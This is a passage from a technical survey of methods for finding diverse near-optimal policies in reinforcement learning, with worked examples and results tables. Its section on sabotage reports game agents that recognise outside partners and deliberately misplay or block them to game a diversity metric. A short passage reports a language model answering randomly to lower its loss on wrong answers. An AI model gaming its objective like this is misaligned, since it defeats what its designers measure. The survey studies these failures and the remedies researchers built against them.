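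However, the best-scoring set of incompatible policies need not be complete. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game in which two players must meet at one of four corners, some of which give higher rewards than others. Under LIPO's objective, a set with one policy per corner scores 36 − 48α. A set with two policies for corner A and two for corner B scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α, so the objective favours leaving out half of the corners. Cross-play also requires a partner, so it can't compare two ways through a maze that one agent runs alone.

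### Sabotage

A policy can also lower its cross-play return without learning a new convention, by recognising a partner from outside its training run and then playing badly. Sarkar and colleagues call the recognition signal a handshake. For example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and they then cook normally. If the plate stays there, the first cook ruins the game. Two populations could use the same convention after the handshake and still get a cross-play return near zero.

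Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured this behaviour in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. They trained new agents to score well with themselves and badly with one of four existing Hanabi agents. The baseline was a simpler version of LIPO, which paired the new agent with the existing one in a quarter of games and reversed the reward in those games. To measure sabotage, the researchers counted the cards that the new agent played after hints had already shown they were unplayable. Each entry gives the baseline's figure, followed by the figure for ADVERSITY, Cui and colleagues' own method.

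| Existing agent | Score with itself | Score with the existing agent | Sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86; 24.22 | 0.00; 1.94 | 2.36; 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 23.90; 24.03 | 0.01; 2.98 | 1.14; 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90; 23.94 | 0.00; 7.48 | 2.17; 0.05 |
| OBL | 23.82; 24.11 | 0.00; 9.07 | 2.04; 0.09 |

The baseline agents got cross-play scores that look like perfect diversity by deliberately misplaying one or two cards, since three misplayed cards end a game with a score of zero. They also scored near zero with almost every other agent, including agents they had never trained with.

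ADVERSITY prevents the policy from identifying its partner. At each step, it draws a partner at random and samples hidden cards that fit what the policy has seen, as if that partner had made all the earlier moves. It reverses the reward when it draws the existing agent. Since any history could belong to either partner, the policy can't learn to play badly only with the existing agent. When the existing agent tended to give hints about rank, the new agents consistently learned to use colour to mark playable cards, which is a real change of convention. However, the method requires a lot of computation and depends on hidden information, which Overcooked doesn't have.

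For games without hidden information, Sarkar and colleagues proposed CoMeDi. It starts some episodes with a mixture of partners and then switches to self-play without warning, so a policy that sabotages after a failed handshake risks losing its own reward. CoMeDi agents can still learn to sabotage, though. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues trained CoMeDi agents in a cramped Overcooked kitchen. The agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. When two agents with different conventions played together, they stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop each other from finishing a dish.

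Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner. This requirement rules out actions that hurt the team whatever the partner does, but still allows unfamiliar conventions. Their agents scored 240 in the same kitchen, in both self-play and cross-play. The earlier agents' near-zero scores had therefore come from sabotage, and the new search found no incompatible conventions in that kitchen.

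## Requiring diverse policies to stay near-optimal

TrajeDi, DvD and LIPO each combine return and diversity in a weighted sum. The weight sets how much return a policy can give up in exchange for being different, and it is hard to choose. Suppose a robot already has one good way of walking, and training can give it one of three second policies:

| Second policy | Return | Distance from the first policy |
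|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 100 | 0 |
| Walking with high knees | 91 | 1 |
| Lying on its back and waving its legs | 40 | 10 |

If training maximises return + c × distance, the copy scores highest whenever the weight c is below 6, and lying on its back scores highest whenever c is above 6. No value of c makes the high-kneed walk score highest, although it is the only new way of walking in the table. The switching point also depends on the units, so doubling every reward would move it from 6 to 12.

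Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) saw a similar jump in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, where they trained ten policies to make a simulated two-legged walker stand. As they changed the weight, the policies quickly went from diverse but poor to similar but good.

The alternative is to set a minimum return and maximise diversity above it:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ α · J* for every policy i

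where J* is the best known return and α is now a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose four policies have returns of 100, 95, 91 and 80. With α = 0.9 the bar is 90, so the first three qualify. With α = 0.75 it is 75, and all four do. Return above the bar earns nothing extra, so the search will prefer the 91 policy to the 95 one if it differs more from the others. In the robot example, α = 0.9 selects the high-kneed walk.

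Setting the threshold at a fraction of the best return works only if returns are positive. If the best return is −70, 90% of it is −63, which no policy can reach. Subtracting a margin ε from the best return avoids this problem.

### SMERL: a skill reward above the bar

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, added such a bar to skill discovery. Their method, SMERL, first trains an ordinary agent with SAC, a common algorithm that also rewards some randomness, and takes this agent's return as the best possible return, R*. It then trains one network with several skills:

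1. Draw a skill z at random and run an episode with it.
2. Give the agent the task's reward at every step.
3. If the episode's return was at least R* − ε, add DIAYN's reward for visiting states that reveal the skill.
4. Update the policy and the discriminator.

The reward at each step is

r + c · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z|s) − log p(z))

where R is the episode's return and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With R* = 100 and ε = 10, an episode with a return of 91 earns the skill reward and one with 89 doesn't. SMERL still has a weight, c, but a policy that sacrifices too much return loses the whole bonus, which makes a large weight less dangerous. Kumar and colleagues settled on c = 10, whereas a plain sum of the two rewards worked best with 0.5.

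In an empty square arena, six SMERL skills took distinct paths to the opposite corner, while nearly all of SAC's paths were straight. The main experiments used three simulated robots, with five skills each and three seeds. After training, the researchers put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few time steps, or switched off some motors. They ran each skill once in the altered environment and kept the one with the highest return. SMERL did at least as well as SAC on every combination of robot and alteration, whether SAC had one policy or five. It usually matched or beat the plain sum, but did worse when the walker's motors failed.

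The table gives the returns of all five skills for one cheetah that had to reach a target. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Force on the joint | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 |

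Skill 5 was the best without a force but only fourth best at a force of 300, so the alternatives were useful. But with obstacles, skill 5 was the best at every height, so choosing between skills did not improve performance.

The first row also shows that SMERL encourages near-optimality without guaranteeing it. Only skill 4's return is within 10% of skill 5's. Skill 3's return in that row may be a fluke, since it improved to −87.5 under a force of 100. The tests also weren't entirely blind, because the researchers chose c and ε by trying several values on one of the obstacle environments.

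Kumar and colleagues also prove that SMERL's ideal objective prepares an agent for a certain class of altered environments. The best policy in the altered environment must have been near-optimal in the original and must follow the same trajectories in both. Blocking a route in the maze qualifies if another route is nearly as short. But the proof requires at least as many skills as there are deterministic near-optimal policies. The maze would need more than 10¹⁸ skills, because policies count separately even if they differ only in their actions on squares they never enter. The proof is therefore little help in predicting what five skills will cover.

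The near-optimality requirement also doesn't stop skills from differing only in a knee angle. It may even encourage such small differences, because they reduce return only slightly.

### DOMiNO: a weight that adjusts itself

In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) found that rewards based on telling skills apart were sensitive to how the procedure started and could settle on poor solutions. They replaced these rewards with one based on successor features, the average features that a policy will encounter if it continues. A feature might be the angle of a joint or whether a foot is down, so this is the same kind of quantity as RePPO's descriptor. DOMiNO, the method that followed, trains all its policies together in one network. It rewards policy i for moving away from its nearest neighbour j:

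r_d = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where φ(s, a) is the list of features at the current step and ψ is a policy's average. Suppose the features record which feet are down. Policy i keeps its left foot down 50% of the time and its right foot 70%, and for policy j both figures are 60%. The difference is (−0.1, 0.1), so policy i earns 0.1 whenever its right foot is down and loses 0.1 whenever its left foot is.

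A second version adds attraction, modelled on the Van der Waals forces between atoms. It multiplies the reward by

1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the distance the user wants. With ℓ₀ = 1, the factor is 0.875 at a distance of 0.5 and zero at 1. At 1.5 it is about −2.4, which pulls the policies back together. Once they are far enough apart, they can concentrate on the task.

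To keep each policy near-optimal, DOMiNO uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number that training adjusts according to whether a constraint holds. Each policy has its own, μ, and receives

σ(μ) · r + (1 − σ(μ)) · r_d

where r is the task's reward and σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^−μ) keeps the weight between 0 and 1. If the best return is 100 and α is 0.9, a policy with a return of 80 has its μ raised, so the task matters more. At 95 its μ falls, and diversity matters more. The first policy always receives only the task's reward, and its current return serves as the estimate of the best.

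With α = 0.9, ten walkers learned to stand on both legs, to stand on either leg with the other held forwards or back, to spread their legs and to stamp. Lowering α gave more diverse sets with lower returns. Zahavy and colleagues also tried SMERL's rule with DOMiNO's diversity reward. This reached a similar balance of diversity and return only after they tuned its extra weight, and the best weight for ten policies gave no diversity for sets of other sizes. The theory behind DOMiNO's updates covers convex problems, and maximising the distance between policies isn't one, so the evidence that it works is experimental.

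The researchers then altered the walker's body or its surroundings, gave each of the ten policies ten trial episodes, and ran the best one 40 more times. That policy did about as well as a single policy trained only for return after small changes, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much after larger ones. They had chosen DOMiNO's settings without looking at the altered environments, which makes this a fairer test than SMERL's. The test still measures how useful the set is, and two or three good alternatives among the ten could be enough to produce the gain.

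A constraint on the average return also leaves a loophole. The robot could walk normally in five episodes out of six and lie on its back in the sixth. Its average return would be exactly 90, which meets the constraint at α = 0.9. Its average features would be 10/6, or about 1.7, away from those of the first policy, compared with 1 for the high-kneed walk. The mixture would therefore score higher on diversity, although it contains no new way of walking. Checking individual episodes after training would reveal this.

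### Constraining the behaviour instead

Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, turn the problem round. Their method, QDAC, asks for a particular behaviour and maximises the return of policies that show it:

maximise J(π_z) subject to ‖E[φ(s, a)] − z‖ ≤ δ

Here z is the requested list of average features and δ is the allowed error. If z is (0.1, 0.6), a two-legged robot must keep one foot down 10% of the time and the other 60%, and move forward as fast as it can while doing so. One network predicts return and another predicts successor features. A multiplier λ between 0 and 1 balances the two:

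(1 − λ) · V − λ · ‖(1 − γ)ψ − z‖

where V is the predicted return, and the factor 1 − γ turns the discounted sum ψ into an average. The multiplier depends on the state as well as on z, so training can put more weight on the requested behaviour in states where the robot can't yet produce it.

QDAC produced 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance than other methods across six simulated tasks. It has no minimum return, so a user who requests backward movement gets the best backward gait even when the task rewards moving forwards. This helps with enumeration because the user can collect policies with returns of 100, 95, 91 and 80 and decide afterwards whether α should be 0.9 or 0.75, whereas DOMiNO must be retrained for each value. But the user must choose the features, and a failed request is as ambiguous as an empty cell in MAP-Elites.

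### DUPLEX: when the policies collapse

Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, took on a harder task than standing or walking when they tried to train ten driving styles in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They measured diversity from the steering, brake and throttle, the wheel angles and the distances to the track edges. DOMiNO's policies all drove alike, even with α = 0.01. At that setting a policy needs only 1% of the best return, so the collapse came from a failure of the search rather than a shortage of acceptable alternatives.

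Leon and colleagues' own method, DUPLEX, gives up the learned multiplier by default. It scales the diversity reward to a chosen proportion of the return, which corrects for differences in units, and then multiplies it by

σ(k · (v − βv*) / v*)

where v is the policy's average return, v* is the average return of a policy trained only on the task, β sets the bar, and k sets how sharp the bar is. In Gran Turismo they used β = 0.97 and k = 5. If v* is 100, a policy that matches it gets 54% of the scaled diversity reward, one at 80 gets 30%, and one near zero gets less than 1%. DUPLEX is therefore closer to a weighted sum whose weight adapts than to a strict constraint.

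In three runs of at least a week each, DUPLEX learned driving styles that were both different and fast. With β set to zero, the most diverse policies differed in how they failed to finish the track, much like the Ants that filled archive cells by standing still.

A second problem appeared when one network had to work under many conditions. DOMiNO can no longer keep a running average of each policy's features, so it has to predict them, and bad predictions make the diversity reward unstable. DUPLEX averages two predictions and includes the policy's randomness in what it predicts. On simulated walkers and Ants trained with gravity between 6 and 15, it learned good and varied policies, while the version of DOMiNO with predicted features did not. Some of DUPLEX's policies also worked at gravities of 3 and 24. But the predicted differences sometimes jumped by an order of magnitude late in training,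 and DUPLEX needed a special rule to rescale them.

### Entropy above a quality bar in language models

The same constraint can apply to text. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model predicts which answers people would prefer and a penalty keeps the new model close to a reference model. If π_ref is the reference model and β now sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives answer y to question x a probability proportional to

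π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Two equally good answers thus keep the same relative probabilities they had in the reference model. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead maximises entropy while requiring the average reward to be at least what RLHF achieves. The optimal policy under its method, QEMPO, is proportional to exp(λ · r(x, y)), with λ large enough to reach that average.

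Suppose a question has two good answers with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, RLHF changes these to about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. QEMPO can reach the same average reward with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.01.

Pan and colleagues trained four models on pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4's ratings, which stood in for human preferences. Each entry gives the diversity of repeated answers, averaged over wording, meaning and grammar, followed by a quality score out of 10 from GPT-4o.

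| Model | Before training | RLHF | QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.29; 6.00 | 40.36; 6.30 | 42.90; 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.29; 5.32 | 41.79; 5.68 | 43.77; 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.33; 7.78 | 36.95; 7.90 | 38.72; 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.51; 7.67 | 38.03; 7.80 | 39.24; 7.84 |

QEMPO was more diverse than RLHF on all four models without losing quality. On the two larger ones, the gain in quality was within the variation between runs.

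They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. At first its entropy grew out of control and its rewards fell sharply, because the model could reduce the loss on problems it got wrong by answering more randomly. Rewarding entropy only when the answers were correct stabilised training, much as SMERL gives its skill reward only when the return is high enough. With one attempt per problem, QEMPO and RLHF solved about the same share. With more attempts, QEMPO solved a larger share than RLHF, especially on harder problems, so some of the added variety was useful.

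But entropy counts any two distinct texts as different, even if they are two wordings of the same argument. The extra solved problems suggest that the model sometimes reasoned differently, but they don't show how many methods it had. The constraint also applies to the average reward, so the model can meet it while giving a few bad answers among many good ones.

### Slow learners and poor reference policies

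A return threshold can also eliminate a good strategy before it is fully trained. Suppose a robot can shuffle or gallop. Halfway through training, the shuffle has a return of 80 and the gallop only 30, but with more practice the gallop would reach 100. In DOMiNO with α = 0.9, the threshold at that point is 72, so the galloping policy's weight shifts from diversity to the task. This does no harm if galloping better is the quickest way to raise the return, but if switching to shuffling is quicker, the gallop disappears. SMERL's threshold is fixed at its final value from the start, so its skills learn from the task's reward alone until they reach it, and by then they may all be shuffling.

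MAP-Elites avoids this problem because it compares policies only within a cell. A 90% threshold would have discarded the 1 m policy whose descendants became the two best in the one-legged robot's archive. Leon and colleagues similarly object that DOMiNO's multipliers and attractive forces can limit diversity when a new behaviour needs a lot of exploration before it performs well.

Ordinary exploration methods don't reliably solve this, since they can improve the return by finding a single better strategy. Another remedy is to search for trajectories before training any policies. An evolutionary search varies whole action sequences, for example by bending the smooth curves that a robot's joints follow, and collects different sequences that earn high rewards. Training then starts from this set. Bending a curve changes a whole movement, whereas randomly changing a network's weights may only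 make the robot twitch. But a fixed sequence can't react to what happens, so this search may miss strategies that need constant correction, such as balancing on one foot.

The bar is also only as reliable as the return used to set it. SMERL took its reference from a single SAC seed, DOMiNO uses its own first policy, and QEMPO uses the average reward of an RLHF model. In Seaquest, a bar at 90% of the best separately trained PPO policies' score would be only about half the score that RePPO reached. A policy just above that bar would count as near-optimal only because the reference policies had missed the better strategy. In SMERL, an unusually lucky reference run sets the bar too high. If no skill reaches it, none receives the skill reward, and the task can appear to have only one solution.

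## Finding strategies one at a time by excluding earlier ones

In the maze, twenty agents found only routes A and B. Anyone who wants a third route can keep changing the seed, or can stop rewarding the first two. Zhang, Yu and Turk (2019) describe the same choice in *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks*: run the algorithm again and hope for a different policy, or change the reward so that it leads to one. The second option gives a simple loop:

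1. Train a policy in the usual way.
2. Run it and record its strategy.
3. Change the reward so that anything similar to a recorded strategy earns nothing.
4. Train a new policy from scratch and return to step 2.

After the first pass in the maze, reaching the exit by route A no longer earns the 100 points, so the next agent probably learns route B. Once both are excluded, an agent is more likely to find route C, because the reward no longer draws it to A before it tries C's rare first turn. It still has to try that turn, though, and exclusion doesn't guide it there.

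*A Sequential Niche Technique for Multimodal Function Optimization* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) uses this loop with a genetic algorithm. After each run, it lowers the quality of every solution near the one just found. In one version, a solution at distance d from the one found keeps the fraction (d/r)^α of its quality if d is less than a chosen radius r. With r = 2 and α = 2, a solution at a distance of 1 keeps a quarter of its quality, and one at a distance of 2 or more keeps all of it.

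*Derating NichePSO*, a thesis on methods of this kind, gives the cost of blind restarts for comparison. If q solutions are equally likely, finding all of them takes on average

q × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/q)

runs, or about 8 for four solutions and 29 for ten. If some solutions are rarer than others, it takes more. Exclusion could ideally do it in q runs, but the user has to choose the radius before knowing how far apart the solutions are.

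### A fixed list instead of a moving target

Methods such as DvD and DOMiNO train a population of policies at once, so each policy has to differ from others that are still changing. Two policies may move towards the same unused behaviour at the same time. In the loop above, the earlier policies have finished training, so the policies that a new one must differ from stay fixed during each run.

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, compared the two approaches. Training M policies together means solving

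maximise J(π₁) + … + J(π_M) subject to D(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every pair

where D measures how different two policies are and δ is the smallest difference allowed. For ten policies, this gives 45 constraints that all have to hold at once. A sequential search maximises one J(πᵢ) at a time and compares πᵢ only with earlier policies, so even the tenth policy has just nine constraints.

A sequential search can miss better combinations of policies because an early choice can rule them out. Suppose a behaviour is a position on a line. The return is 10 at position 0, 9 at positions −1 and 1, and 0 everywhere else, and two policies must be at least 2 apart. Training them together gives −1 and 1, with a total return of 18. A sequential search takes position 0 first, which leaves only positions with a return of 0, so its total is 10. If the required distance is 1, the sequential search finds 0 and 1, with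 a total of 19.

Fu and colleagues prove that halving the required distance between strategies always lets the sequential search match or exceed the total return of the best population at the full distance. The proof assumes that every run finds the best policy still allowed, which real training doesn't guarantee.

Sequential search did better than training the policies together in a simple test where an agent earned a reward for reaching any of several landmarks. With four landmarks and four policies, sequential search found 3.5 landmarks on average over six seeds, while joint training found 2.0. With five landmarks, they found 4.5 and 2.2. Fu and colleagues explain that the jointly trained policies converged only when they explored very little. Sequential search also doesn't need the number of policies to be fixed in advance, but it can take longer because its runs can't happen in parallel.

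### Reward-Switching Policy Optimization

A search by exclusion needs a rule for deciding when a trajectory is too similar to an earlier strategy. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, base theirs on how unlikely the agent's actions would be under each earlier policy πⱼ. Their method, RSPO, accepts a trajectory only if

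−Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy j

Suppose an earlier maze policy gives the most likely move in each square a probability of 0.91 and each of the other three moves 0.03. A trajectory of ten most likely moves scores 0.9. Replacing one of those moves with a less likely one raises the score to 4.4, and replacing two raises it to 7.8. If δ is 5, RSPO rejects the first two trajectories and accepts the third.

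RSPO gives the task's reward only to accepted trajectories, and gives rejected ones a bonus for moving away from the earlier policies. Without the bonus, it could learn nothing from rejected trajectories, and early in training it may reject nearly all of them. SMERL does roughly the reverse, rewarding difference only after the agent has done well at the task.

The bonus has two forms. The first is −log πⱼ(a|s), which rewards actions that an earlier policy would rarely take. The second uses a network trained to predict the rewards that an earlier policy receives, and gives the agent a bonus where those predictions are wrong. This favours situations that the earlier policy rarely encountered.

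An agent could satisfy the rule without finding a new route, by following route A but walking into a wall twice on the way. This policy would score about 8 against the earlier policy for route A, so RSPO would accept it. Its return would be 88, the same as for route D, so with A, B and C excluded, the next run might learn it instead of D. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can end up at the edge of what the constraint allows without being a real local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve). They say a suitable threshold δ often reduces the problem, and by default they set it to a fraction of the score a completely random policy would get.

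One test of RSPO was Monster-Hunt, in which two players move around a 5 × 5 grid with a monster and two apples. An apple is worth 2 points. If the players catch the monster together, each earns 5, but a player who meets it alone loses 2. Ordinary training, restarted 20 times, produced only players that ate apples. In 20 rounds, RSPO also found pairs that waited for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and pairs that chased it together, which is the best strategy. There are many places to wait, so excluding them one at a time can use up many runs on small variations. RSPO found the chase only when it used the second form of the bonus. On two maps from the strategy game StarCraft II, it found four visibly different ways of winning in four rounds, while four restarts found two.

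RSPO did less well when Fu and colleagues tested it on simulated football. They counted strategies by the route the ball took between players. The table gives the number of strategies found by four policies, averaged over three seeds. SIPO is Fu and colleagues' own sequential method.

| Situation | Restarts | RSPO | SIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
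| Counter-attack | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Corner kick | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

In two of the three situations, RSPO found fewer strategies than changing the seed did, although the difference for corner kicks was within the variation between runs. A player far from the ball can move at random without affecting the attack, and a measure based on actions counts this as new behaviour. SIPO instead rewards policies for reaching states far from those that earlier policies visited. RSPO's switching between rewards may also have been a problem, since Fu and colleagues found only 1.0 to 1.3 strategies when they kept SIPO's measure but switched rewards as RSPO does.

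*Diversity for Contingency* (Rietz and Stork, 2023) excludes individual actions. In every state, a new policy may take only actions that all the earlier policies were unlikely to take. This avoids balancing a bonus against the task's reward, but it is too strict when good strategies overlap. If every route through a maze began with the same corridor, the second policy could not go down it.

### Reward randomisation

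Excluding a strategy is one way of changing the reward. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, change it at random instead, and they don't need to know which strategies earlier runs found. Their main example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. With one of their sets of payoffs, a player receives:

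| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 4 | −10 |
| Player hunts hare | 3 | 1 |

The game has two equilibria, here meaning pairs of choices that neither player can improve on by changing alone. Both players can hunt the stag and get 4 each, or hunt hares and get 1 each. If the partner picks at random, though, hunting the stag earns −3 on average and hunting hares earns 2. Gradient descent therefore pushes a new agent towards hunting hares. Hunting the stag is better only when the partner does so more than 11 times out of 12.

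Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often ordinary training reaches the better equilibrium from random starting policies. The limit is about 16% for these payoffs and falls to about 2% if the −10 becomes −100.

Their method has three stages:

1. Draw several random sets of payoffs and train a separate pair of agents on each.
2. Test every pair in the original game and choose the best one.
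3. Continue training that pair with the original payoffs.

In many of the altered games, stag hunting isn't risky, so the agents learn it easily. When they return to the original game, each already has a partner that hunts stags, and neither gains by switching. If the payoffs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the chance that at least one of N pairs learns to hunt stags is at least 1 − 0.6^N. This bound is 92% for five pairs and more than 99% for ten, however large the penalty in the original game.

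The method also found the joint chase in Monster-Hunt. It produced stranger behaviour in a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller cells. When the altered payoffs made the players share all their rewards, the smaller player learned to wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it. Under other payoffs, the players took turns giving each other part of their mass. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, agents trained only on the original payoffs never cooperated and scored 3.3, while the pair that Tang and colleagues selected and trained further scored 8.9.

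Someone enumerating strategies would have to run the third stage on every pair, because a strategy learned in an altered game may not last under the original payoffs. For example, a player with a separate score has little reason to wait to be eaten. Several altered games can also produce the same strategy. Changing payoffs at random is practical only when the reward has a few clear parts, such as the points for an apple or for the monster.

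### Twenty seeds and a sequential search in ice hockey

The most direct comparison between repeated seeds and exclusion comes from the games company Electronic Arts. Human testers check the goalie in its ice hockey game NHL 26 for exploits, which are unintended ways of scoring that work too well, and must repeat the check whenever the goalie changes. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an earlier automatic tester that is rewarded for avoiding paths already tested. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues applied exclusion to the goalie in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), using a method they named RAID. They wanted a method simple enough for testers to adjust themselves, and they chose sequential training partly because of the instability Leon and colleagues found in one version of DOMiNO.

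The agent controls one attacking player against the game's own goalie. It uses the same buttons and sticks as a person and acts only once every five frames, so that a human player could copy what it learns. It receives rewards for scoring, moving the puck closer to the net and taking promising shots. Training uses SAC and stops when the agent scores on 90% of attempts or has not improved for 50,000 steps.

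As a baseline, Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents with different seeds. Nine learned a snapshot, a quick forehand shot, from the left side of the goal, and 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. No other strategy appeared. If there had been ten equally likely strategies, 20 runs would have found about nine of them.

RAID trains the first agent in the same way. It then lets the agent score 100 goals and records the average position of the shots and the most common type of shot. From then on, a goal gets no reward if it uses the same type of shot as a recorded strategy and comes from within 2 m of that strategy's average position. The game's developers helped choose this rule, and testers can change the distance or start the list with strategies they already know. If an agent scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts after training, RAID leaves its strategy off the list, because a later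 run might learn to score more often with the same shot.

Fuchs and colleagues ran two searches, each from a different seed. In their first ten rounds, both found the two baseline strategies and eight more. The team showed its first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiments used an older version of the game in which those exploits still worked. People still had to judge which strategies were exploits and which were acceptable ways to score.

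The extra variety cost little more than extra seeds would have. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer, or 84 minutes per round, while the baseline runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each. The other search continued for 30 rounds and took 48 hours. Its new strategies became rarer as it went on:

| Rounds | Strategies added to the list |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 6 |
| 21–30 | 3 |

The researchers stopped it by hand at that point. The total of 19 depends on the similarity rule, and they expect a rule based only on position would have given fewer. A backhand from 2.1 m away counts as a new strategy even if it exploits the same weakness in the goalie as an earlier one. The 10% cut-off is also far below the 90% at which training stops, so the list can include strategies much less effective than the baseline's two.

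The rule describes only the shot, but the play before it also varied. In rounds 12 and 13, the agents shot from almost the same position but approached it from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot. Two different approaches that ended with the same shot from the same place would have counted as one strategy.

### What the hockey search missed

The two searches found mostly similar strategies in a different order, but each search's eighth strategy was missing from the other's list. A single search can therefore miss strategies that the same method can find, and a lack of new strategies in later rounds is as ambiguous as an empty cell in MAP-Elites.

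Averaging also hid part of one agent's strategy. The agent learned to take wrist shots from two positions, depending on where it started. The recorded position was the average of all 100 shots, and about a third of them came from more than 2 m from that average. Later agents could therefore still earn reward for copying part of this strategy. In a more extreme case, an agent might take half its shots from one spot and half from another 5 m away. The average would lie 2.5 m from both, so RAID would exclude a position the agent never shot from and leave both real positions available. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before recording them.

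Some agents unexpectedly scored without shooting. The reward counted these goals from the start, but the first version of the program recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot. These goals were therefore never added to the list, and later agents could keep earning reward for them. The team fixed this by recording the puck's last position before the goal.

Finally, RAID can't confirm that a repair has worked. If a search finds a certain exploit 80% of the time, one search in five will miss it even when the repair has failed, and the exploit will seem to be gone. Running the old agent against the new goalie isn't conclusive either, because the agent has learned to beat one exact version of the goalie. A slight change can make the agent fail even if a person could still use the same exploit. Testers therefore have to try the old exploit by hand.

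## Ridge Rider: branching along the Hessian's eigenvectors at a symmetric saddle

*Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) uses the shape of the loss to choose where to look for new solutions, whereas excluding a known strategy only keeps the next run away from it. The method starts at a point where the gradient is zero, finds the directions in which the loss curves downwards, and moves a separate copy of the parameters along each one. The reward stays the same throughout, and nobody has to specify in advance how the solutions should differ.

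### Curvature where the slope is zero

At a point with zero gradient, the slope can't indicate which way to go, so the method looks at curvature instead. For a network with n parameters, the Hessian H is the n × n table of second derivatives of the loss. The entry in row i and column j measures how fast the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. An eigenvector of H is a direction e that H only stretches, shrinks or reverses:

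H e = λ e

If e has length 1, the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along e. If the gradient is zero and λ is negative, the loss falls both ways along e. The n eigenvectors are at right angles to one another.

An invented loss with two parameters is enough to show how the method works:

L(x, y) = −2x² − y²/2 + x⁴ + y⁴/16 + x²y²

The loss has four minima, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), all with value −1. At the origin, the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvectors lie along the axes, with curvature −4 along x and −1 along y.

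This origin is strictly a local maximum, because the loss falls in every direction. Adding a third parameter z that contributes z² to the loss would make it a saddle, and everything below would still hold because descent would shrink z to zero. Parker-Holder and colleagues' two-parameter illustration also starts at a maximum. The method needs only a zero gradient and at least one direction of negative curvature.

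### Why descent misses the y minima

Near such a point, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance travelled along an eigenvector by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, this factor is 1.4 for x and 1.1 for y. Suppose a run starts at (0.0001, 0.01), less than one degree away from the y axis:

| Steps | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0029 | 0.0259 |
| 20 | 0.0837 | 0.0673 |

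After 20 steps x is already larger than y, and the run ends at (1, 0).

With very small steps, x grows as the fourth power of y, so x grows about 100 millionfold while y grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. To stay small, x must start below roughly 10⁻⁸, a millionth of y's starting value. A calculation that includes the other terms of the loss shows that descent started 0.01 from the origin reaches a y minimum from only about four in ten million directions. A million restarts in random directions would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a y minimum at least once.

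Descent misses the y minima because it starts near the origin, where the curvature along x is four times the curvature along y. A run that started further from the origin could reach them easily.

### Following a ridge

Parker-Holder and colleagues use "ridge" to mean an eigenvector that the search keeps following as the parameters change. Ridge Rider can take a step of length α along the eigenvector or in the opposite direction, regardless of the gradient's size. From the origin, it sends copies along +x, −x, +y and −y. If each copy continues until the loss stops falling, the copies reach all four minima.

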